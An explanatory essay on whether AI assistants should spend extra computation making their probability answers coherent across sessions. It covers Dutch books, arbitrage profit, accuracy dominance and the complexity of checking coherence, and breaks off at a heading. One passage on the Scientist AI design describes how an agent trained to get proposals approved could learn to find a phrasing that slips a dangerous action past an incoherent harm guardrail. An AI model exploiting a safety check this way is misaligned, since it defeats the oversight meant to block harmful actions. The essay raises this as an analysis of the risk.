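# Speed or Coherence: Should an AI Assistant Spend Computation on Making Its Answers Agree?

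## What coherent answers are and what they cost a language model

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes its replies in small units called tokens. One model serves many people at once and handles each conversation, or session, separately. Unless the developer has given it a memory, it has no access to what it wrote in other sessions, so its answers do not always agree with one another. Making them agree takes extra computation, which costs money and often makes the user wait. People who build and study these systems differ on how much extra computation is worthwhile.

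Suppose the staff of a firm share one AI assistant. A buyer asks how likely a shipment is to arrive by Friday, and the assistant answers 70%. In a separate session, a colleague planning for delays asks how likely the shipment is to miss Friday and gets 45%. A production manager asks how likely it is to arrive by Thursday and gets 75%. Each number looks plausible by itself, but they contradict each other. The shipment either arrives by Friday or misses it, so the first two probabilities should add up to 100%, not 115%. A shipment that arrives by Thursday has also arrived by Friday, so the Thursday probability can't be higher than the Friday one. Relying on these answers, the buyer may turn down a backup supplier while the colleague pays for one.

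*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a commercial case. The model Jev returns probabilities or choices instead of text, so a firm's software can, for instance, send a support ticket to the billing team when the probability of a refund request passes a threshold. In the documentation for one version, Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, showed a question and its negation, asked in separate requests, with probabilities that summed to 1.19. The company advised users not to expect arithmetic identities to hold between separate questions, and later removed the examples.

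### Coherence, consistency, calibration and accuracy

Questions are linked when their answers logically constrain one another, as with a claim and its negation. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all, whether or not they are accurate.

Logical consistency applies the same idea to yes-or-no answers, which are consistent if they could all be true together. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Macaw, an older question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Some tasks also allow the answer "unknown" for claims that the given premises do not settle. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) states that negating a claim in these tasks must swap "true"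 and "false" and leave "unknown" unchanged. Models can break even this rule when they are given the claim and its negation in separate prompts.

Coherence can be local, holding within one answer or conversation, or global, holding across all of a system's answers in every session. The shipment forecasts are not globally coherent, although no single session contains a conflict. A consistency check asks a model linked questions and measures how far its answers violate the constraint that links them. It is appealing largely because it works without anyone knowing what actually happened.

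Calibration and accuracy, unlike coherence, depend on what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events it considers 70% likely happen. Accuracy is closeness to the truth. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09.

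Answers can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster who puts probability one on a single absurd outcome, every stock price rising by exactly 150%. All of this forecaster's answers come from one distribution, so they are perfectly coherent and would pass any consistency check, but the forecasts are worthless. The same applies to conduct more broadly, since a system can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while its beliefs and goals are both terrible, as Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

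More surprisingly, answers can be calibrated but incoherent. Kato's example is an event that happens on half of all occasions. A model gives a probability of 1 that the event will happen when it will and 0 when it won't, so it is always right. But the same model always gives a probability of 0.5 that the event won't happen. The event fails to happen half of the time, so the answers to each question, taken alone, are perfectly calibrated. Yet the two probabilities always add up to 0.5 or 1.5 rather than 1.

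Kato proves that calibrated answers are coherent on average. In the example, the average answer to each question is 0.5, and the averages sum to one, as they should. So a single pair that sums to 1.19 does not refute TypeSafe AI's claim that Jev is calibrated. But Kato also reports tests by Li and colleagues in which Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, each requested separately, summed to 1.14 on average. Calibrated probabilities for such labels cannot sum to more than one on average, except through sampling error.

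### De Finetti's theorem and the arbitrage profit

Incoherence comes in degrees, and the standard way to measure it uses bets. A stated probability is treated as a price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.40, anyone may buy or sell, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities stated for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

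Anyone who prices bets using incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for each way of breaking the rules of probability. For example, if someone prices a bet on a certainty below its payout of 1, the bookie buys it and keeps the difference. If A and B exclude each other and someone prices "A or B" differently from A plus B, the bookie buys whichever side is cheaper and sells the other. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

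The loss is "sure" only if the bets take place. An incoherent person can decline to bet, and a bookie who took the wrong side of every bet would guarantee that person a gain. For language models, the bets are usually imaginary. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit as a measure of incoherence, since nobody can trade on the predictions they collected.

Their measure, the arbitrage profit, is the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked. List the events 1 to n and let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. List also the outcomes, meaning the finest distinct ways in which things could turn out as far as these events are concerned. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. A bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it, and so gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j. The arbitrage profit is then

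max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible, with a total stake of at most 1. Without that limit, a bettor who had found any Dutch book could scale it up forever. This optimization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. An answer of zero means that the probabilities are coherent.

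The same number is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest gap on any single event. To prove this, suppose the bettor faces an opponent who picks the outcome. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes instead makes no difference, because some single outcome is always at least as bad for the bettor as any distribution. By a minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the opponent commits to a distribution before the bettor stakes anything. The bettor then does best to put the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and expects to earn exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent set. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives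 essentially the same proof and credits the result to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's tests on stock forecasts, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's next daily return falling between minus one standard deviation and zero (A). It gave 0.3833 to a return between zero and plus one standard deviation (B), and 0.8167 to a return between minus one and plus one (A or B). The probabilities of A and B sum to 0.7833, so a ticket on "A or B" costs 0.0334 more than separate tickets on A and B. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on A and a third on B, and sells a third of a ticket on "A or B".

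| Outcome | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet against "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| B happens | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Neither happens | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | +0.0111 |

Rounding can put the last digits off by one. The guaranteed profit is a third of 0.0334, or 0.0111. The distance form gives the same figure. Raising the probabilities of A and of B by 0.0111 each and lowering that of "A or B" by 0.0111 makes the three coherent, and no smaller adjustment does. For the Jev pair that summed to 1.19, the bettor would sell half a ticket on each side and keep 0.095, more than eight times as much.

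An arbitrage profit means little without the list of questions used to calculate it, because adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it. A model that answers coherently about a claim and its negation may fail when also asked about a third claim that bears on both.

The list also determines how hard the arithmetic is. The linear program takes time polynomial in the number of events and outcomes, as Andrews notes, but the number of outcomes grows quickly. If one stock's daily return is sorted into four ranges, there are four possible outcomes for one day and 256 for four days. Deciding whether a large set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy stresses, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Checking only small, fixed-size groups of linked claims stays manageable. Exact global coherence is out of reach for an assistant that answers millions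 of questions, however much its owner is willing to spend, so the practical choice is which groups of answers to reconcile.

The money pump is the counterpart of the Dutch book for preferences. It is a series of trades, each acceptable by the trader's own preferences, that leaves the trader worse off for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, the academic pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with A again, $60 poorer.

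### Why one model disagrees with itself

A person who has just given a 70% chance of arrival by Friday will usually remember it when the next question comes, but a model in a new session has no record of its earlier answers. It computes each answer from the text it is given, and no step compares the result with answers it gave other users.

Dragonevskiy traces part of the trouble to training. Language models learn by predicting text from authors who contradict each other and write in different styles. Suppose that half of the authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that style gives a slight clue to which half an author belongs to. The best possible predictor might then put 60% on the claim after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. Both numbers are correct predictions of the text, but they conflict when one assistant gives them to two users who phrase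 the question differently. A bettor could buy a ticket at 0.40, sell one at 0.60 and keep the difference. Ordinary training never scores one claim across two contexts, so by this argument more data and bigger models do not remove the conflict. The proof shows how a conflict can arise, but it concerns an idealised predictor and a corpus with two kinds of author. Developers also train assistants further after this stage, so the proof does not establish how large the conflict is in a finished product.

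The same question can also get different answers by chance, because a model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that even with this randomness turned off, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models doesn't always produce exactly the same result.

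A model's answers tend to vary more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. The same researchers gave four models several equivalent versions of each question and sampled each version five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, it was more common for one answer to be right and the other wrong when the two wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on the question set TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Linked questions necessarily differ in wording, so a model's answers to them can disagree for this reason even when the logic between them is trivial.

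Some answers that seem to conflict are not evidence of incoherence. A question may have two reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options and still have to name one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) used 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations and put each one to leading OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 times. The models took the same position every time on 71 to 94% of the questions. This result helps correct studies that count every varying answer as a contradiction. But the test would not detect the shipment problem, because a model could answer 70% to one question and 45% to its negation all 20 times and still be rated fully stable.

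Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, and the model they studied most closely gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions. Its forecasts were still incoherent. This kind of conflict, which remains when someone rewords the questions or asks them again, is called persistent incoherence. Distinguishing it from random variation matters when choosing a remedy, because repetition can average out random variation but can't remove a conflict that is the same every time.

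### Buying agreement at answer time

Answer-time computation is the computing done after a question arrives. It costs money and takes time, and one can change without the other. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a single chain of reasoning has to be generated in order, however many machines are free. Separate chains can run at the same time. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the number of tokens in the longest chain to measure delay and the total across all chains to measure cost. When a small model made 64 parallel attempts at competition mathematics problems, the longest chain averaged about 31,600 tokens and the total about 945,700. Generating one attempt at a time and stopping once enough of them agreed cut the total to 680,000 tokens, but the delay grew more than twentyfold because the attempts no longer ran in parallel.

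Parallel work also adds some delay, because the user waits for the slowest chain and the chains may compete for the same hardware. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) reports that, on a single graphics processor, parallel passes take about 1.5 to 2 times as long as one direct answer, whereas the delay of sequential passes grows roughly in line with their number. Several short attempts can also take longer than one long attempt. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), eight attempts without reasoning took less than half the time of one attempt with reasoning on one set of programming problems, but longer than the single attempt on another set.

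With those prices in mind, a developer has five main ways to buy agreement after the question has come in.

1. Let the model reason longer before it answers. This adds delay and expense together, because the extra tokens form one chain. The hope is that the model will think of the negation, or of the parts of a whole, and adjust its answer to fit. Length alone is no guarantee: in Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) the two most coherent models were the ones that reasoned least.

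2. Sample several answers to the same question and average them. The samples can run in parallel, so this adds mostly expense. The arbitrage profit of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the separate profits, so averaging is safe in that sense. It removes random variation only.

3. Ask the linked questions together, in one prompt. The model can then see its other answers as it writes. The reply is longer and so a little slower, but one call replaces several. Somebody has to know beforehand which questions belong together, and users in separate sessions do not.

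4. Query the linked questions separately and reconcile the answers. The assistant takes the user's question, generates its negation or its component parts, and puts each to the model in a fresh session. Those queries can run in parallel and add only expense, while generating them and reconciling the results are extra steps in sequence and add delay. Andrews mentions a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues in which a supervisor agent, a further use of a model, reconciles differing forecasts of the same event.

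5. Hand the answers to a solver, or check them against stored beliefs. A solver is an ordinary program that finds the nearest set of answers to satisfy the logic. Given 70% for arrival by Friday and 45% for missing it, it could return 62.5% and 37.5%. It can start only when the answers are in, so it adds delay, very little for a handful of claims and a great deal for a large tangle of them. A store of beliefs keeps earlier answers and brings them to bear on new ones, as in BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021. The lookup has to come before the final answer, so it too adds some delay. In return, a shared store lets an answer in one session constrain an answer in another, which the other methods cannot do unless someone carries the earlier answers across.

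## The case for enforcing coherence

A developer who enforces coherence makes the assistant reconcile related answers before anyone relies on them, and accepts the extra computation and delay. De Finetti's theorem gives one reason to do this, since an assistant with incoherent probabilities could be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Accuracy is a stronger reason because it matters to anyone who reads the answers, while few people use an assistant to bet against it.

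### Accuracy dominance

Suppose an assistant gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and, in another session, gives its negation 0.6 too. If the claim is true, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. If the claim is false, the errors swap and the total is the same. Answering 0.5 both times would give two errors of 0.25, for a total of 0.50 in either case. We can therefore tell that the second pair of answers scores better without knowing whether the claim is true. One set of probabilities dominates another if it scores better in every possible outcome.

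The example illustrates a general result. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for every incoherent set of probabilities over a finite list of events, some coherent set scores better however the events turn out, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. De Finetti had already proved this for squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce used the idea to argue that incoherent degrees of belief are needlessly inaccurate, whether or not anyone bets on them.

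For squared error, the proof is geometric. The probabilities an assistant gives to a claim and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square. Each possible outcome is a corner of that square, (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent pairs lie on the line between these two corners. The total squared error is the squared distance from the assistant's point to the corner for the actual outcome. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners. With more questions, the coherent sets of probabilities fill a flat-sided shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the same reasoning applies.

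For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed gain is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. Correcting the shipment forecasts from 70% and 45% to 62.5% and 37.5% reduces the total error by about 0.011, which is small compared with the original error of 0.29 if the shipment arrives on time and 0.79 if it doesn't.

The theorem covers every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. Someone who has 0.6 confidence in a claim expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster could expect to reduce it from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6. Predd and colleagues assume that the total score is the sum of the scores for each answer, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination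 Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker conditions.

The guarantee covers the pair of answers, but a user usually asks an assistant only one of the questions. If the claim is true, moving from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the error on that answer from 0.16 to 0.25. The error on the negation falls by more, from 0.36 to 0.25, but this doesn't help a user who asked only about the claim. Reconciliation improves that user's answer only if the claim is false.

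How often people ask each question also matters. Suppose that 99 users ask about the claim and one asks about its negation. Moving all the answers to 0.5 would raise the total squared error from 16.2 to 25 if the claim is true. A safe correction still exists, but it has to change the answer to the rare question far more than the answer to the common one. Answering 0.598 for the claim and 0.402 for its negation reduces the total error by about 0.04, whether the claim is true or false. So a solver that treats the two questions equally can make the assistant's answers worse on average, even though the theorem guarantees a lower error for each pair when both questions count equally.

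Dominance also does not settle which coherent answers to give. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but gives a probability of 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which dominates Joshua's. But since Joshua knows the coin's bias, he should give 0.2 and 0.8. That pair does not dominate his, because if the coin lands heads its squared error is 1.28 and his is 0.68. However, its expected squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the even pair. Joyce responds that calling one thing worse than another in every respect does not recommend the other. Joshua should go back to the evidence rather than adopt the even pair because it dominates his own.

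The same advice suits an assistant. A solver that sees only the two numbers would return 0.5 and 0.5. A model that detects the conflict and reviews its information about the coin might correct the one answer that was wrong. The best version of enforcement therefore has the model review its answers when they conflict. This takes more computation than running a solver, and no theorem guarantees that the review will improve the answers.

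### Getting closer to coherence

Exact global coherence is out of reach, but removing only part of an assistant's incoherence is still useful. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that, under suitable scoring rules, moving an incoherent set of probabilities in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set improves the total score in every outcome and reduces exposure to Dutch books at every step. For example, when Joshua moves both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.22, the total squared error falls from 0.68 to about 0.657 however the coin lands, and the guaranteed loss per unit staked falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

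The guarantee applies only along that line, not to every reduction in incoherence. Probabilities of 0.9 for a claim and 0.15 for its negation add up to 1.05, so they are much closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. But if the claim is false, the first pair has a total squared error of 1.53 and the second has 0.52. A developer who chooses between models only by their incoherence scores could pick the worse forecaster.

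Defenders of approximate coherence can reply that the score still measures something about accuracy. Incoherence measured by squared distance equals the largest guaranteed reduction in squared error that the assistant could have made. An assistant that gives the pair 0.6 and 0.6 misses a guaranteed reduction of 0.02, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.15 misses only about 0.001. Turning down a free $90 seems a worse mistake than turning down a free $1, so perhaps the second pair is in one respect more rational. This argument needs the extra premise that the size of the missed gain matters to rationality, which is intuitive but has no conclusive argument behind it. It also evaluates the assistant's reasoning rather than the result, so it does little for a user who was told 0.9 for a false claim.

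Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that such grades depend on luck. Two people, A and B, have incoherent opinions about a coin's bias. They toss it once and update by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. B is less coherent than A before the toss and remains so if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, A becomes the less coherent one. Neither has reasoned badly, so Babic thinks a verdict on which of them is more rational should not depend on how the coin lands.

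The objection assumes that incoherent people should update roughly as coherent people do. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule is not defined for incoherent starting probabilities, and they derive a condition on updating plans that covers both kinds of people. The updating rule may therefore be part of the problem. Babic also finds the other half of the case compelling, that getting closer to coherence reduces exposure to Dutch books. For someone choosing between two models, the objection matters mainly for testing, since the model that is more coherent on one body of evidence may not remain so when the evidence changes.

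Konek disputes the half that Babic accepts. Konek argues that being open to a Dutch book is a defect, but that the size of the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide decisions. Suppose one option pays 3 if Joshua's coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real bias, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6.

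Suppose two colleagues face this choice with an assistant that answers as Joshua does. One asks about heads, hears 0.2, and correctly picks the second option. The other asks about tails, also hears 0.2, and wrongly picks the first. If a solver moves both answers to 0.5, it removes the incoherence and the Dutch book, but the advice gets worse because both colleagues now pick the first option.

Konek aims to repair the argument. A proper scoring rule can measure practical value as well as accuracy, because it reflects how a probability performs over a range of possible decisions. Konek shows that if the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some way of moving toward coherence is certain to improve both. This restores the general case for partial enforcement, but the improvement is again in a total, and the colleague who switched to the worse option is still worse off.

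### Systems that combine probabilities

The gap between the total and the single answer matters less when one system uses all the answers. Software that multiplies and adds a model's probabilities sends the model the linked questions, so inconsistent answers directly affect its result.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an ambitious example. Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, can answer a question in two ways. It can give a probability directly, which is fast but, in their words, "potentially incoherent". Or a second part, the Explainer, can propose statements that bear on the answer, after which the Predictor estimates how likely they are and how likely the answer is given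 each possibility. Averaging over the possibilities then gives the final probability. If z ranges over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities, the two routes should agree, because any single probability distribution satisfies

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over z.

This is the law of total probability. Scientist AI needs it to hold, at least approximately, because the Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or carries out an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of specified harms, and the system does not proceed if the estimate is too high. The actual rule compares the odds of harm with the odds if the system gives no answer, but a simple threshold is enough to show the problem.

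Suppose the system may run a database script only if the chance of serious data loss is below 1%. The Predictor's direct estimate is 0.8%, so the script is allowed. But for the same script and evidence, the Predictor also gives a 90% chance that the backup is sound, with a 0.2% chance of loss in that case, and a 10% chance that the backup is corrupt, with a 12% chance of loss. The weighted average is 0.18% plus 1.2%, or 1.38%, so by this estimate the script is not allowed.

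The 1% limit is meant to exclude a level of risk, but with an incoherent Predictor, whether an action passes can depend on how the question about its risk is asked. Using the higher of the two estimates would be more cautious, but splitting the question by some other possibility could give an even higher one. An attacker could also look for the version of the question that gets a dangerous action approved, and an AI agent trained to get its proposals through might learn to find it without anyone intending this.

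The routes could agree on an estimate of 0.8% and still be wrong if the evidence supports 5%. But Bengio and colleagues see a safety benefit beyond stable verdicts, because a Predictor that concealed a danger would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many linked questions. An explanation that sounded plausible but didn't support its conclusion would break the consistency constraints, and the training objective would penalise it. They accept that this check would miss any knowledge a model has but cannot put into words. They also expect that no real Predictor will ever represent a perfectly consistent distribution. Scientist AI is so far a set of requirements and arguments, so it is clearer why it needs coherence than whether it can achieve it.

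Potash's *Latent Coherence* applied the two-route test to seven current models without such training. When the routes disagreed badly, neither was reliably more accurate. The averaged answer was closer to the truth in 64% of such cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The direction of the disagreement also varied from item to item, so a developer could not remove it with a fixed correction. A system that combines these models' judgments has to reconcile them case by case or accept the errors.

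### One adviser behind the answers

People also combine answers, usually without treating it as a calculation. Someone who asks an assistant whether a supplier is reliable, and a week later asks how much spare stock to keep, will probably assume that both answers rest on the same view of the supplier. The assistant has the same name and manner in both conversations, and a human adviser who had changed views in between would normally say so. On this argument, incoherence misleads users even when each answer is reasonable by itself, because users wrongly assume that the answers come from a single view of the world.

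Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher whose work on betting preceded de Finetti's, thought of the laws of probability as an extension of logic to partial belief. On that reading, the main problem with someone open to a Dutch book is that they value the same thing differently depending on how it is described, rather than that they might lose money. A user who relies on such an adviser inherits this inconsistency even when no one is betting.

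The strength of this argument depends on what users expect, and a developer can try to change those expectations, as TypeSafe AI did with its warning to Jev's users. A warning takes much less computation than reconciliation, but it leaves users to find the conflicts themselves, and the buyer in the shipment example cannot see what the assistant told a colleague in another session. The argument is therefore strongest for assistants that several people share, or that one person consults about the same project for months.

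### Do the theorems require coherence?

Writers on AI safety have often made the broader claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another it could have chosen. Maximising expected utility means ranking options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Their theorem does not cover dominated strategies. Other theorems do, but they either concern only probabilities or assume some of the axioms.

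Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but it may not. Such gaps in preference can seem to expose an agent to a money pump, in which the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar, and neither swap goes against a preference. The owner can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. An agent that knows which trades are coming and plans ahead can follow this policy without acting against its preferences, and it still won't be an expected-utility maximiser.

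Gustafsson, whose example had an academic pay a dean $60 for nothing, defends money-pump arguments as arguments about what rationality requires, not as predictions about advanced AI. The original version fails against an academic who looks ahead, because they would stop trading in time. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the academic with contract A and make no more offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if they refuse that, to swap A for C. The academic prefers C to A, so they would accept the last offer. Knowing this, they would take B at the second step, since they prefer B to C. Their first choice is therefore between B and A minus $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay the dean at once to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

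That deals with circular preferences. For gaps in preference, the dispute is about whether past options matter. Gustafsson holds that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what one can still get, which rules out Thornley's policy because it depends on what the agent gave up. Thornley sees no reason for an agent to accept that restriction when it loses nothing by ignoring it. The policy also requires a record of rejected options, so a language model without memory between conversations could follow it within one conversation and still lose the dollar across two.

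The case for coherence is stronger for probabilities than for preferences, because de Finetti's theorem and accuracy dominance don't assume that preferences are complete. Thornley doesn't dispute that incoherent probabilities allow a set of bets with a sure loss. But the step from these results to what anyone ought to do remains open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Dutch book argument needs the premise that a person's probabilities make the corresponding bets acceptable, and some versions add that the person will take them. The accuracy argument needs the premise that the total score over the linked questions is what matters.

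An assistant can also give a range or no figure at all, which is the counterpart to the gap between the egg and the album. Neither theorem applies to a probability that the assistant never stated, so this avoids the conflict without extra computation, but it doesn't help a user who needs a number.

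## The case for fast answers that may conflict

A developer can instead let the assistant answer each question separately, quickly and with little computation, and accept that some answers will conflict. The philosophical support for this policy comes mostly from work on bounded rationality, which asks how an agent with limited time, memory and computing power ought to think. Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist who began this work, wanted to judge how people reason as well as the beliefs they end up with. In the blog series *Inquiry under bounds*, the philosopher David Thorstad contrasts Simon's approach with a "Standard Picture", the view that rationality is just coherence. On that view, the same standard applies to "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", though their minds can do very different things. On the bounded view, how an agent ought to think depends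 partly on how much of its limited resources the thinking uses.

*Typical models* (2011) calls reasoning "oblivious" when the reasoner answers each query without considering earlier answers. Oblivious reasoning is usually faster because there is less to keep track of, but it can produce contradictions. An assistant that starts every session afresh is oblivious in this sense. *Typical models* treats the contradictions as unacceptable and looks for questions that a reasoner can answer obliviously without contradicting itself. Bounded rationality theorists first ask how much time and computation it would take to avoid the contradictions.

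### Why complete checking is out of reach

The linear program for the arbitrage profit has to list every joint outcome, and n independent yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ of them. A hundred such questions have about 10³⁰ joint outcomes, which is too many to list.

A cleverer method might avoid the list, but *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proves that the general problem of checking whether probabilities are consistent is NP-complete. Small cases are easy, like the puzzle by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that the paper starts from. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.3, the statement "A is false or B is true" can't have a probability of 0.6. A is false with probability 0.2 and B is true with probability 0.3, so the statement can have at most 0.5.

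If the probabilities of m statements are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 outcomes produces them all. Anyone who has that distribution can check it by adding up the outcomes' probabilities, but finding it may be very hard. A method that found it quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in their field, but nobody has proved it.

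The proof by Georgakopoulos and colleagues turns a colouring puzzle into a set of probabilities, and the same can be done with an exam timetable. Suppose an assistant gives every exam at a college a one-in-three chance of falling on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant is also certain that no exam falls on two days and that exams with a student in common fall on different days. These probabilities are coherent exactly when a three-day timetable without clashes exists. If one exists, rotating its days gives three timetables, and giving each a probability of 1/3 produces the assistant's numbers. If none exists, no outcome fits the certainties. So anyone who could always tell whether the assistant was coherent could also always tell whether the college's timetable was possible.

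In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak uses an imaginary computer to illustrate how quickly such tasks outgrow any physical machine. The computer uses a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. If it had started at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it would by now have finished the table for 136 independent propositions but not for 137. Cherniak assumed a universe 20 billion years old, which would allow just one more proposition. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind holds about three million items, and concludes that the mind's program must be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to run but formally incorrect or incomplete.

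Cherniak (1981) argued in *Minimal Rationality* that, to count as having beliefs, a creature must draw some of the obvious inferences and remove some of its inconsistencies, but need not draw or remove them all.

These results concern the worst case, however. Small groups of linked claims remain manageable, since ten propositions have at most 1,024 outcomes, which an ordinary solver handles easily. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found a fast method for larger sets in which each statement involves at most two propositions and the links between propositions never form a loop. Forecasts for a delivery could fit that description if each stage depends only on the one before.

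Even problems without such structure are often easier than the worst case suggests. *On the greedy algorithm for satisfiability* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1992) studies a standard kind of logical puzzle in which each constraint involves three propositions. The method guesses whether each proposition is true, then repeatedly flips the guess whose change would satisfy the most additional constraints. For the vast majority of puzzles that have a solution, this almost always finds one. The result covers yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, and a failed search does not prove that the answers conflict. Still, it means that NP-completeness alone is a poor reason not to try to make answers agree.

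Scale remains a problem even for simple checks. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) imagines a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Comparing every pair of these 3,000 beliefs takes 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, that is about 156 eight-hour days, not the six years or more given in the paper. A fast program could do it in minutes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of beliefs, so an assistant that gives ten million answers a day would have about 50 trillion pairs to compare. Comparing pairs also misses some conflicts. "The shipment will arrive by Friday", "the invoice will arrive by Friday" and "they won't both arrive by Friday" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

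Arkes and colleagues argue that comparing only related beliefs still requires someone to go through the beliefs first to find out which are related. For an assistant, this search may take more computation than the arithmetic that follows. A solver can immediately reconcile answers of 70% and 45%, but the assistant must first discover that two employees asked about the same shipment.

### Harman on clutter

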